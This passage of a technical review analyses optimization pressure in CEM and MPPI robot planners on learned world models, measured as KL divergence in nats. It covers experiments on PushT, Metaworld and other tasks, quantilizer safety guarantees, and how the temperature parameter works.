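To test this, they ran the fourfold search on the PushT and Metaworld tasks with the same seeds and number of rounds. Before computing any real-outcome costs for the larger search, they committed to four predictions, all of which proved correct. They predicted that, with both models, the rank correlation across tasks between the change in predicted cost and the change in real-outcome cost would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

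| Setting | Successes, 300 → 1,200 samples | Median predicted cost | Median real-outcome cost | Correlation of changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM (96 tasks) | 62 → 70 | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.67) |
| PushT, JEPA-WM (96) | 68 → 70 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.24 (−0.04 to 0.50) |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM (112) | 45 → 43 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | −0.10 (−0.36 to 0.13) |
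| Metaworld, JEPA-WM (112) | 27 → 34 | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.19) |

Costs are for the lowest-cost candidate in the last round, and successes are for the final mean. The contrast between the environments is clear for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM it has the predicted sign, but the interval for the difference includes zero. A further prediction was that the larger search would gain at most three net successes on Metaworld, but with JEPA-WM it gained seven. That gain could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and in nine of the fifteen newly solved tasks the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit for success.

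The PushT gains also need some caution. When Jia and colleagues repeated the ordinary search with two more random seeds, successes ranged from 61 to 63 with DINO-WM and from 61 to 68 with JEPA-WM. The larger search's 70 successes are well above that range for DINO-WM but only slightly above it for JEPA-WM. The larger search also solved about the same share of PushT search failures (16 of 52) as scoring failures (3 of 10), and it failed on nine tasks that the smaller search had solved. The failure labels describe a whole setting better than they predict which individual failures more candidates will fix.

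On Metaworld, $\ln(N/K)$ rose by 1.39 nats in every round, but the median predicted cost fell by only 3%. The original search had probably come close to the lowest predicted cost it could find. If the overoptimization curve is plotted against predicted improvement, the sweep therefore covers a short stretch of it, and a flat result there is weak evidence about what would happen further along.

### Choosing from a fixed set

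A larger CEM run changes both how many plans the planner samples and where it samples them. To isolate the effect of the number of plans, Jia and colleagues collected a fixed set of plans for each task, executed all of them, and drew 400 random subsets of size $n$. From each subset, they took the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This is nearly best-of-N, with the fixed set as the reference distribution.

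The PushT sets contained 900 candidates recorded from CEM. The Metaworld and RoboCasa sets contained action sequences cut from demonstrations with similar start and goal positions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with DINO-WM.

| Set of plans | $n$ | Lowest predicted cost | Lowest real-outcome cost | Any plan in the subset succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 1 / 5 / 900 | 35 / 65 / 69 | not measured | 35 / 67 / 73 |
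| Metaworld | 1 / 5 / 30 | 45 / 54 / 50 | 45 / 68 / 80 | 45 / 77 / 95 |
| RoboCasa | 1 / 5 / 30 | 57 / 53 / 52 | 57 / 73 / 80 | 57 / 80 / 88 |

On PushT, choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost nearly always finds a successful plan when the subset contains one. On Metaworld, the success rate of this choice rises at first, peaks between 5 and 12 plans, and then falls, even though the larger subsets contain far more successes. JEPA-WM gives almost the same curve. The decline comes from tasks where the model ranks plans badly. In the third of tasks where it ranks them worst, success with DINO-WM fell from 42% with one plan to 32% with thirty, while in the third where it ranks them best, success rose from 47% to 63%.

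This is the closest thing in the study to an overoptimization curve for a sampling planner, and here N can be converted into nats. The subsets never repeat a plan, so selection is somewhat stronger than the best-of-N formula gives. Choosing the best plan from a subset of 5 of the 30 corresponds to 0.9 nats, from a subset of 12 to 1.8 nats, and from all 30 to 3.4 nats. The peak on Metaworld therefore lies between about 0.9 and 1.8 nats from a random choice among the 30 demonstration plans. These values don't apply directly to a CEM run that starts from a broad Gaussian, because its reference distribution is different.

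The evidence for the downturn is also weak. Jia and colleagues devised the analysis after seeing all their other results, and they label it post hoc. The split into thirds uses the real costs of the same plans, so it describes where the decline occurred but doesn't predict it. The drop from the peak is only a few percentage points, and even the overall gain from one plan to thirty is uncertain. With DINO-WM, that gain was 8 tasks out of 168 (95% interval −6 to 22). Choosing by real-outcome cost gained 58 tasks over the same range (interval 47 to 69), so the sets contained plenty of good plans that selection by predicted cost missed.

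## Elite fraction and number of iterations

The elite fraction $\rho$ and the number of iterations $L$, along with the number of candidates, control how CEM narrows its search. For a single iteration, $\rho$ converts exactly into nats. $L$ has no such conversion, because the KL divergence after several iterations depends on the shape of the cost, changes in the proposal's width, and sampling noise.

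### One round of selection

Suppose a planner keeps the lowest-cost fraction $\rho$ of the reference distribution $p$ and draws its plan from that set, $E$. Every plan in $E$ becomes $1/\rho$ times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. The log ratio is the same for all surviving plans, so its average is easy to compute:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \int_E \frac{p(x)}{\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{\rho}\,dx = -\ln\rho .$$

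Keeping the lowest-cost fraction $\rho$ of samples applies $\ln(1/\rho)$ nats of optimization pressure, so keeping a tenth applies 2.30 nats, and each halving of $\rho$ adds 0.69. This formula holds only if costs are continuous, without ties, and the batch is large enough for the elites to represent the true lowest-cost fraction.

CEM then replaces the elites with a Gaussian $g$ that has their mean and variance. If the reference distribution is also Gaussian, this step can't raise the divergence, because

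$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p).$$

The identity holds because $\ln(g/p)$ is a quadratic function of the plan, and any such function has the same average under $q$ and $g$. The first term on the right is never negative, so the refitted Gaussian is at most $-\ln\rho$ nats from the reference. The same argument applies to planners that fit a separate variance to each coordinate, as long as the coordinates are also independent under the reference distribution.

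In a simple example, the plan has a single coordinate, the reference distribution is standard normal, and the cost falls steadily as the coordinate increases. With $\rho = 0.1$, the elites have a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.411. The refitted Gaussian is 2.01 nats from the reference, a little under the limit of 2.30. If the planner moves only the mean, the mean-shift KL (half the squared displacement, measured in standard deviations) is $1.755^2/2 = 1.54$ nats.

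### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers call the first step, elite selection without the refit, quantilization. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in its post *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about an agent whose objective omits something its operators care about, such as a stock-trading program that makes money without regard to whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer uses the flawed objective to rank actions from a trusted base distribution, then picks at random from the top fraction. For a planner, the base distribution would be the reference distribution.

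This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody wrote into the objective. Let $h(x)$ be any harm that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h] = \frac{1}{\rho}\int_E h(x)\,p(x)\,dx \le \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_p[h].$$

If a random reference plan has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody, a plan drawn from the best tenth has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, even if the designer doesn't know which plans are dangerous. The quantilizer has the lowest expected predicted cost of all selection rules that give this guarantee for every possible harm. A rule gives the guarantee exactly when it makes no plan more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, and a quantilizer makes the plans with the lowest predicted cost exactly $1/\rho$ times as likely.

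The guarantee is also tighter for elite selection than for best-of-N at equal KL. Best-of-N with 26 draws is also 2.30 nats from the reference, but it makes the top-ranked plans nearly 26 times as likely, so its limit on harm is 26 times the reference level, compared with ten times for elite selection. KL averages the log ratios, and harm can concentrate where the ratio is largest. Elite selection has the same ratio for every plan it keeps, so it has the smallest worst case that a given KL allows.

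In the invented example with one flawed plan per thousand, the planner gives the flawed plans the lowest cost, so keeping an elite fraction ρ multiplies the chance of a flawed plan by 1/ρ, the largest increase possible. Keeping the best 10% raises that chance from 0.1% to 1%, and the average true cost is 1.07. At 1%, the chance is 10% and the true cost is 1.20. At 0.1%, every surviving plan is flawed and the true cost is 3.00. The true cost is lowest at an elite fraction of about 6%, or 2.8 nats, whereas best-of-N reaches its lowest true cost at 2.1 nats.

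*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises this danger as an objection. Performance may seem to improve as the designer lowers the fraction, while the risk grows until a failure that may be sudden. The survey also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. These are hard to answer for planners. LeWorldModel's standard Gaussian is convenient for sampling, but nobody has certified it as safe. Ten times the harm of random arm movements could be serious if the robot works next to people.

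### Refitting and repeating

CEM starts with the same elite set as a quantilizer but lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. If some elites pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average may hit it. Fitting a Gaussian also spreads probability over plans outside the elite set. In the one-coordinate example, the refitted Gaussian makes some plans 15.5 times as likely as the reference does, above the limit of ten. If the width stays fixed, the KL is lower, at 1.54 nats, but the ratio is unbounded, so there is no guarantee for rare harms. Plans five standard deviations from the reference mean, for example, become about 1,400 times as likely.

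Repeated selection weakens the guarantee even for an idealized planner that never fits a Gaussian. The best tenth of the best tenth is the best hundredth of the original distribution. After $L$ rounds with elite fraction $\rho$, the planner keeps the best $\rho^L$ of the original distribution. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the original is exactly $-L\ln\rho$ nats, and expected harm can grow by a factor of up to $\rho^{-L}$. Thirty rounds at 10% give a factor of $10^{30}$, which is too large for the guarantee to offer any protection. Each round limits the increase to a factor of ten relative to the previous round's proposal, but there was reason to trust only the first proposal.

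In that idealized planner the nats from successive rounds add up. With Gaussian refits they don't, as the one-coordinate example makes clear:

| Rounds | Sum of $-\ln\rho$ | Full KL, fixed width | Position of mean, refitted width | Mean-shift KL, refitted width | Full KL, refitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.48 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 38.5 | 2.95 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
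| 10 | 23.0 | 154 | 2.98 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| 30 | 69.1 | 1,386 | 2.98 | 4.4 | 30.6 |

With a fixed width, every round moves the mean by 1.755 standard deviations, so after $L$ rounds it is $1.755L$ standard deviations from the reference. KL grows with the square of that distance, giving a total of $1.54L^2$ nats. After thirty rounds the total is 1,386 nats, although the KL of each round taken alone is only 1.54 nats.

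When CEM refits the width, the proposal shrinks to 41% of its previous width in each round. The steps its mean takes shrink in proportion, from 1.755 to 0.722 to 0.297 reference widths, and their sum approaches $1.755/(1-0.411) = 2.98$. The KL from the mean shift therefore levels off at about 4.4 nats. The full KL keeps rising by 0.89 nats per round because the proposal keeps narrowing around a nearly fixed mean. It would be infinite for a distribution concentrated on a single executed plan.

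Between round 5 and round 30, the full KL nearly quadruples while the mean moves by less than 0.04 standard deviations. An overoptimization curve plotted against full KL would show a long flat stretch there, and one plotted against mean-shift KL would squeeze all 25 rounds into a tenth of a nat. Neither quantity is a good guide to the quality of the plan. About one reference plan in 700 has a predicted cost at least as low as the final mean's, which is 6.5 nats on Yudkowsky's measure. Best-of-N with the same 9,000 evaluations would typically reach about 3.8 standard deviations, with a KL of 8.1 nats. On this cost, CEM produces a worse plan with almost four times the KL, because its proposal narrows too early. A linear cost is a hard case for CEM because it has no minimum, but early narrowing is a familiar enough problem that some implementations limit how narrow the proposal can get.

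The result also depends on how the cost lines up with the coordinates. Suppose 50 coordinates contribute equally to a linear cost, and CEM fits each variance separately. Selection then reduces each coordinate's width by less than 1% per round. After 30 rounds at $\rho = 0.1$, the mean has moved about 47 standard deviations and the KL is about 1,100 nats. The bottom row of the table has the same elite fraction and number of rounds, but its full KL with refitted width is 30.6. Action limits and costs with a minimum would stop a planner long before the mean moved that far.

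### Nats that come from noise

Part of the KL after a refit comes from sampling noise. In a coordinate that doesn't affect the cost, the elites are a random sample, and the mean of $K$ standard normal draws has an expected squared error of $1/K$. The expected mean-shift KL is therefore $1/(2K)$ nats per coordinate, or $D/(2K)$ for $D$ irrelevant coordinates. With 60 such coordinates and ten elites, this is 3 nats in one round, more than the 2.3 nats that CEM can gain from keeping the best tenth. With 50 coordinates and 30 elites, it is 0.83 nats. Random error in the fitted variances adds about as much again, which explains the 1.7 nats in the earlier example of randomly chosen elites.

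The noise accumulates roughly in proportion to $L$, because independent errors don't reinforce one another as steps down a slope do. It adds about $D/K$ nats per round once the variances are included. A planner with LeWorldModel's PushT settings (50 coordinates, 30 elites, 30 rounds) that chose its elites at random would end up about 50 nats from its reference distribution. With 60 coordinates and ten elites, it would end up about 190 nats away. Much of this distance arises because the proposal narrows by chance. After 30 rounds, the typical width of an irrelevant coordinate falls to 18% of its starting value with ten elites and to 59% with 30 elites.

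An engineer who sees a KL divergence of 60 nats in a planner's logs can't tell how much of it is due to the cost. They could estimate the rest by shuffling the predicted costs among the candidates before every refit and recording that run's KL divergence as a baseline.

### How many rounds planners need

In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) ran CEM on LeWorldModel at 12 settings, from 60 to 30,000 scored plans per decision. They wanted a baseline for a small network that maps the current and goal encodings to an action without search. They tested each setting on 100 episodes per task, with one random seed.

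The best of the 12 settings solved 86% of episodes on a two-room navigation task (compared with 84% for the default setting), 90% on PushT (82.5%), 68% on a cube-moving task (67%) and 76% on Reacher (70%), where a jointed arm has to reach a target. The default setting used 30 rounds of 300 plans, and its rates are averages over three seeds of 200 episodes. A success rate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, and the highest of 12 noisy results tends to overestimate the true rate. So the best setting was probably not much better than the default on any task, except perhaps PushT.

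However, these are maxima, so they cannot show a downturn. The sweep also changed the sample count and the iteration count together. Nguyen and colleagues list 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 samples and 2, 5, 10 and 30 iterations, which would make 16 combinations, not 12. They don't give the number of elites. If it stayed at the default of 30, the settings with 30 samples kept every candidate, so there was no selection.

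Their search-free network used the same encoder and succeeded 98.7% of the time on the cube task and 99.7% on Reacher, so the tasks themselves did not set CEM's ceiling. The predicted cost might have limited CEM, but so might the 25 commands it executed between images, since the network received a new image after every command. The sweep cannot separate these two explanations.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, isolated the number of rounds more cleanly. In their CEM experiments, they fixed the batch at 300 plans and kept the elite selection unchanged. For each pairing of a world model with a task, they increased the number of rounds from one until it passed a test on development episodes. To pass, it needed a 95% posterior probability of losing no more than two percentage points of success compared with the full 30 rounds. They then ran both the chosen number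 of rounds and the full 30 on 100 new episodes. The table gives the chosen number, with the success rates at that number and at 30.

| World model | PushT | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 15: 88%, 85% | 4: 74%, 71% | 24: 82%, 82% | 9: 91%, 91% |
| Fast-LeWM | 8: 89%, 95% | 4: 73%, 68% | 24: 81%, 82% | 15: 94%, 94% |
| C-JEPA | 8: 79%, 82% | 12: 85%, 82% | – | – |
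| INTACT | 8: 94%, 95% | 1: 100%, 98% | 1: 100%, 85% | 1: 100%, 100% |

Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The exception is INTACT on Reacher, where one round solved every episode and 30 rounds failed on 15 of 100. That gap is too large to be sampling error, and it can't come from picking a lucky result, because Li and colleagues chose the budget on other episodes. It is the clearest case here of more rounds making a sampling planner worse.

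Unlike the other models in the table, INTACT starts CEM from an action suggested by a learned actor. If that action is already good, further rounds can move the proposal away from it toward plans with underestimated costs. This explanation for the decline is plausible but untested, and two budgets are too few to show where the decline begins. On PushT, the actor alone solved 83% of development episodes, and adding 30 rounds of CEM raised that to 96%.

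Success rate is a poor measure of how the search differed on those PushT episodes. The planner solved 96 of 100 with either eight or thirty rounds, and each setting solved two episodes that the other failed. Yet the first block of actions differed in all 100 episodes, by a root-mean-square distance of 0.351 in the task's action units (95% interval 0.325 to 0.379). In the linear example above, eight refits come to 11.0 nats and thirty to 30.6. A plot of success rate against rounds or nats would therefore show these two planners far apart horizontally but at the same height.

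Li and colleagues also tested PRISM, a world model with a variant of MPPI as its planner, at five budgets on the same 100 cube episodes. Success was 83%, 92%, 89%, 91% and 85% at 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 9,000 scored plans. The rise and fall are consistent with overoptimization but could also be chance. The 600-plan and 9,000-plan budgets gave different outcomes on only 19 episodes, with the smaller budget succeeding on 13 and the larger on 6, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The budget test can also pass a budget too early. In one PRISM run on PushT, it passed a budget after 20 episodes with a posterior probability of 0.956, which fell to 0.510 after all 100.

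### Further steps on the same cost

Iteration counts also apply to planners that follow gradients, which have no elites and no proposal. Chen's careful but narrow experiment compared 4, 8 and 12 updates in 16 cases, using eight PushT scenes with two related predictors. In each case, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, varied the number of updates only for the next decision, and used eight updates for every later decision. Any change in the outcome therefore comes from the one decision that varied.

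The drop from 9 successes to 8 and then 7 came from two losses in one scene, one under each predictor, and the extra updates didn't turn any failure into a success. Under the second predictor, the episode succeeded after four or eight updates with a predicted cost of 21.7, and failed after twelve with a predicted cost of 7.5. In the failure that Chen illustrates, the block's angle was within tolerance, but the task also required the pusher to end near its goal position, and the combined position error was too large. Chen lists the predictor, the latent distance and the later decisions among the possible causes and doesn't choose between them.

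In a much larger comparison, extra optimization mostly helped or made no difference. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, used 52 trained copies of TD-MPC2, a world model with a learned estimate of long-term reward, on 32 simulated control tasks. In each of four CEM rounds, they refined the eight best-scoring candidates with two gradient steps and added the refined candidates to the pool. They counted each gradient evaluation as three model rollouts and gave the baseline enough extra samples to match the total compute.

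They first selected the ten copies where an earlier version of the refinement had lowered the predicted cost most. On those ten, refinement raised the return by an average of 67.8 points (95% interval 31.9 to 103.6), where a perfect episode scores about 1,000. On the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points (−2.9 to 3.4), though a few copies got worse. Nine of the ten were dog or humanoid bodies with long plans of 63 or 114 numbers, where plain CEM probably left the most room for improvement.

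The same data are a reason for caution about using predicted improvement to measure optimization pressure. Across the first 28 copies, the rank correlation between the extra fall in predicted cost and the gain in return was 0.82. Cai and colleagues then committed to their predictions before testing 24 new copies. The correlation in the new copies was 0.16, which is compatible with no relationship.

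### When the wrong plans become elites

The elite fraction shows what share of plans CEM rejects, but not whether those were the right plans to reject. Cai and colleagues measured how much that matters by replacing the elites in the first round only. They used six independently trained world models for each of two simulated bodies, Walker and Cheetah, and ran CEM from four saved states per model. Each run had four rounds, with 256 candidates and 32 elites per round. In one branch, they selected the first elites with the world model, as usual. In the other, they executed all 256 candidates in the simulator and selected the 32 with the lowest true cost. Both branches started from the same candidates and used only the world model for scoring from the second round on.

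The corrected branch produced a final plan with a lower true cost for all 12 models. The average reduction was 0.33 on Walker and 0.77 on Cheetah, as a fraction of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of true cost among the first candidates. In several of the six models that served as a replication, the corrected branch was still behind after the next round, and the advantage held across all models only by the end of the search.

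Both branches ran for four rounds and kept an eighth of their candidates in each, or 2.08 nats per round. Every setting in the configuration file matched, but the true costs were still far apart. A real planner can't use this intervention because it can't execute 256 plans to choose one. The experiment also covered only two tasks with a tracking cost, and one of the four types of world model that Cai and colleagues had trained. They chose that type by a rule that didn't use the intervention's results.

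Before the replacement, they had followed all four types through ordinary CEM runs and checked how well each ranked its own candidates. They measured how often the model and the simulator gave the same candidate in a pair the lower cost. By the last round, this agreement rate was 50.3% on Walker, about chance, and had fallen from 53.5% to 52.3% on Cheetah, even though the proposals had narrowed.

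## What MPPI's temperature trades: cost against KL divergence

CEM ranks plans by predicted cost and keeps the lowest, regardless of how large the differences are. MPPI weights each plan $x$ in proportion to $e^{-S(x)/\lambda}$, where $S(x)$ is its predicted cost. These weights also depend on the size of the cost differences, so the temperature $\lambda$ has the same units as cost. In the derivation of the weights, $\lambda$ multiplies a KL divergence, which is the main theoretical reason to consider KL for the horizontal axis.

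### From free energy to a weighted average

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* to drive a fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track. They assume that the car never executes its steering and throttle commands exactly. A plan $x$ is therefore a sequence of noisy inputs, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $U$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the planner chooses only $U$. The reference distribution $p$ is usually the same noise centered on zero commands.

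1. Define the free energy of the reference distribution, in which cheap plans count most:
$$F = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-S(x)/\lambda}\right].$$
2. Rewrite it as an average over any other distribution $q$ by multiplying and dividing by $q$. This is importance sampling:
$$F = \ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-S(x)/\lambda}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$
3. Apply Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so
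$$F \ge \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[-\frac{S(x)}{\lambda} - \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$
4. Multiply by $-\lambda$, which reverses the inequality:
$$-\lambda F \le \mathbb{E}_q[S] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$
5. Find the distribution that turns this into an equality. It is the tilted distribution,
$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{-S(x)/\lambda}, \qquad Z = e^{F}.$$
6. Project it onto something the planner can command. The Gaussian of covariance $\Sigma$ that minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_U)$ has as its mean the average of $q^*$, so $U = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[x]$.
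7. Estimate that average from samples of $p$, weighted by $e^{-S/\lambda}$ and normalized. If the planner samples around its current plan instead, the weights need an extra factor that favours samples closer to the reference.

In *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026) give a shorter proof of step 5. For any $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[S] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\lambda \ln Z + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

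The last term is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the tilted distribution is the unique minimizer. Suppose again that a plan passes an obstacle on the left or the right with reference probability 0.5 each. Going left has cost 1, going right has cost 2, and $\lambda = 1$. The tilted distribution goes left 73% of the time, with an expected cost of 1.27 and a KL of 0.11 nats, for a total of 1.38. Staying at 50:50 gives a total of 1.50. Always going left gives 1.69, because compared with the tilted distribution it lowers the expected cost by 0.27 but raises the KL by 0.58 nats.

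Williams and colleagues write that the tilted distribution has a lower expected cost than any other. This is true only if the cost includes the KL term, because always going left has a lower expected $S$ than the tilted distribution does.

The projection in step 6 can also undo the selection. Suppose a plan is a single command with a standard normal reference. Commands between −1 and 1 hit an obstacle and have a cost of 1, while all others have a cost of 0. At a very low temperature, the tilted distribution covers only the safe commands. These make up 32% of the reference, so the KL divergence from the reference is 1.15 nats. The tilted distribution's mean is still zero, so with unlimited samples MPPI outputs the zero command, which hits the obstacle.

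The Gaussian that best trades cost against KL minimizes the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_U\,\|\,q^*)$, and would favour one side of the obstacle. Williams and colleagues avoided that direction because it gives a non-convex problem, which is awkward to solve in real time. The KL of MPPI's output, a mean-shift KL, can therefore be anywhere from zero to the KL of the tilted distribution.

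Williams and colleagues call $\lambda$ the inverse temperature, which is misleading because in physics the inverse temperature multiplies the energy, so it corresponds to $1/\lambda$. When they warn that "raising the temperature too high" leaves most plans with no weight, they mean lowering $\lambda$. Wang, Williams and Theodorou (2018) also call $\lambda$ the inverse temperature in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control on Jump Diffusion Processes*. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) uses the same name but writes the parameter as $\beta$.

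### The temperature as an exchange rate

Along the family of tilted distributions, $\lambda$ is the price of a nat. Let $\beta = 1/\lambda$, and take every average under the tilted distribution. The first derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $-\mathbb{E}[S]$ and the second is $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Since $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[S] - \ln Z$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[S]}{d\beta} = -\mathrm{Var}(S), \qquad \frac{d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{d\beta} = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

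Dividing the first by the second, and then converting from $\beta$ back to $\lambda$, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[S]}{d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}} = -\lambda, \qquad \frac{d\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\lambda^3}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, a small further increase in KL lowers the expected predicted cost at a rate of 0.1 per nat. No other distribution with the same KL from the reference has a lower expected predicted cost than $q^*$. For any such distribution $q$, the identity of Fazlyab and colleagues gives $\mathbb{E}_q[S] - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[S] = \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, which is never negative. Choosing $\lambda$ fixes the rate at $q^*$, but the KL between $q^*$ and the reference also depends on the costs.

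A linear cost makes this concrete. Let the plan be a single command $v$ with a normal reference of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the cost be $-gv$. Tilting moves the mean to $g\sigma^2/\lambda$ and leaves the width unchanged, so the projection loses nothing. The predicted improvement is $g^2\sigma^2/\lambda$, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{g^2\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Halving $\lambda$ doubles the improvement and quadruples the KL. With $g = \sigma = 1$:

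| λ | Mean of the tilted distribution | Predicted improvement | KL (nats) | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2,981 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 8 × 10¹³ |

The predicted improvement is a straight line when plotted against $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the scale that Gao and colleagues used. It is also a straight line whenever the costs of reference plans follow a normal distribution.

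### Why equal temperatures are not equal pressure

Because $\lambda$ is in units of cost, its value is meaningful only for a particular cost function. In the linear example, multiplying the cost by 100 without changing $\lambda$ raises the KL divergence 10,000-fold, while multiplying both by 100 leaves it unchanged. Learned costs have no natural scale, since a latent distance depends on how far apart training happened to place the encodings.

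The temperatures that work in practice vary widely between environments. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports a sweep from 0.25 to 512 for planners built on LeWorldModel, with 128 samples and 30 iterations. For each environment, the researchers compared three versions of the model and picked one temperature from the range where all three did well: 4 for PushT, 64 for the cube task and Reacher, and 128 for the two-room task. A plot with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis would put the PushT and two-room planners a factor of 32 apart, although both are in the middle of their useful ranges.

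A fixed temperature does not give constant pressure within one task either, because the spread of costs can change from one moment to the next. If costs are normally distributed and $\lambda = 0.5$, the KL divergence is 2 nats when their standard deviation is 1, but only 0.02 nats when it is 0.1.

MPPI's weights also depend on the gaps between the plans' costs. Replacing the squared latent distance with the unsquared distance changes those gaps, and in general no single adjustment to $\lambda$ can restore the old weights. Best-of-N and CEM choose exactly as before, because the order of the plans stays the same.

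Some planners adjust $\lambda$ while running. *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) uses a rule that resets $\lambda$ at each time step based on the costs of the sampled plans. *CoRAL* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, searches at every planning iteration for the $\lambda$ that spreads the weight over a chosen share of the samples. For such planners, the logged values of $\lambda$ mostly reflect how far apart the costs were.

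### What a finite batch can deliver

The tilted distribution is an ideal that MPPI only estimates. What the planner actually has is a batch of $N$ plans with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$. Their KL divergence from equal weights is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k \ln(N w_k) = \ln N - H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k \ln w_k,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is never negative, so this KL cannot exceed $\ln N$, and it reaches $\ln N$ when one plan has all the weight. For the three plans with costs 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 from the first section, it is 0.02 nats at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.49 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$, out of a possible 1.10.

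Engineers more often log the effective sample size, $1/\sum_k w_k^2$. It equals $N$ for equal weights and 1 when a single plan has all the weight. For the three plans it is 2.9 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.7 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proposes $N/e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as an alternative, which gives 2.9 and 1.8 for the same weights. The usual version is never larger than this one, so anyone who has only the effective sample size can still bound the KL of the weights:

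$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}.$$

The bound is exact for CEM, where 30 equally weighted elites out of 300 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 30 and a KL of $\ln 10$. ESS/N is thus a soft version of the elite fraction. A planner that holds it constant, as *CoRAL* does, caps the KL of its weights at every decision, regardless of the scale of the cost.

In practice the weights can be very concentrated. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2026) reports a mean effective sample size of about 0.3% of 500 samples, or 1.5 plans, over a 200-step run. Weights with that effective sample size have a KL divergence from uniform of between 4.6 and 5.8 nats, out of a maximum of 6.2. The system still settled stably, and the paper describes values of 0.1% to 1% as typical of MPPI. A planner in that range is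 close to best-of-N, whatever its temperature setting.

Once $\lambda$ is far below the gap between the two lowest costs in the batch, MPPI has reached its best-of-N limit, and lowering $\lambda$ further has no effect. In the linear example with 300 draws, the formula gives 32 nats and a mean of 8 at $\lambda = 0.125$. But the best of 300 standard normal draws averages only 2.9, and no weighted average can exceed the best draw. The real planner stops at the best-of-300 value of 4.71 nats. (The KL of its weights is $\ln 300 = 5.70$, about a nat more, because it compares the choice with the batch in hand and not with every batch the planner might have drawn.)

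Engineers still have a reason to lower the temperature. Even with unlimited samples, a positive $\lambda$ generally leaves the weighted average away from the best plan. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) shows that, when there is a single well-defined optimum, this offset vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero, while narrowing the sampling noise does not generally remove it. According to *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026), however, cooling makes the effective sample size collapse and the sampling error rise sharply. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) derives the same tradeoff as a bound. These analyses count any distance from the lowest cost as error, but when the cost is learned and partly wrong, some of that distance may protect the robot.

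### How many samples a temperature needs

The number of samples needed to estimate the tilted distribution grows exponentially with its KL divergence from the sampling distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the log ratio of the two densities stays close to its mean. Their result covers the normalized weights that MPPI uses.

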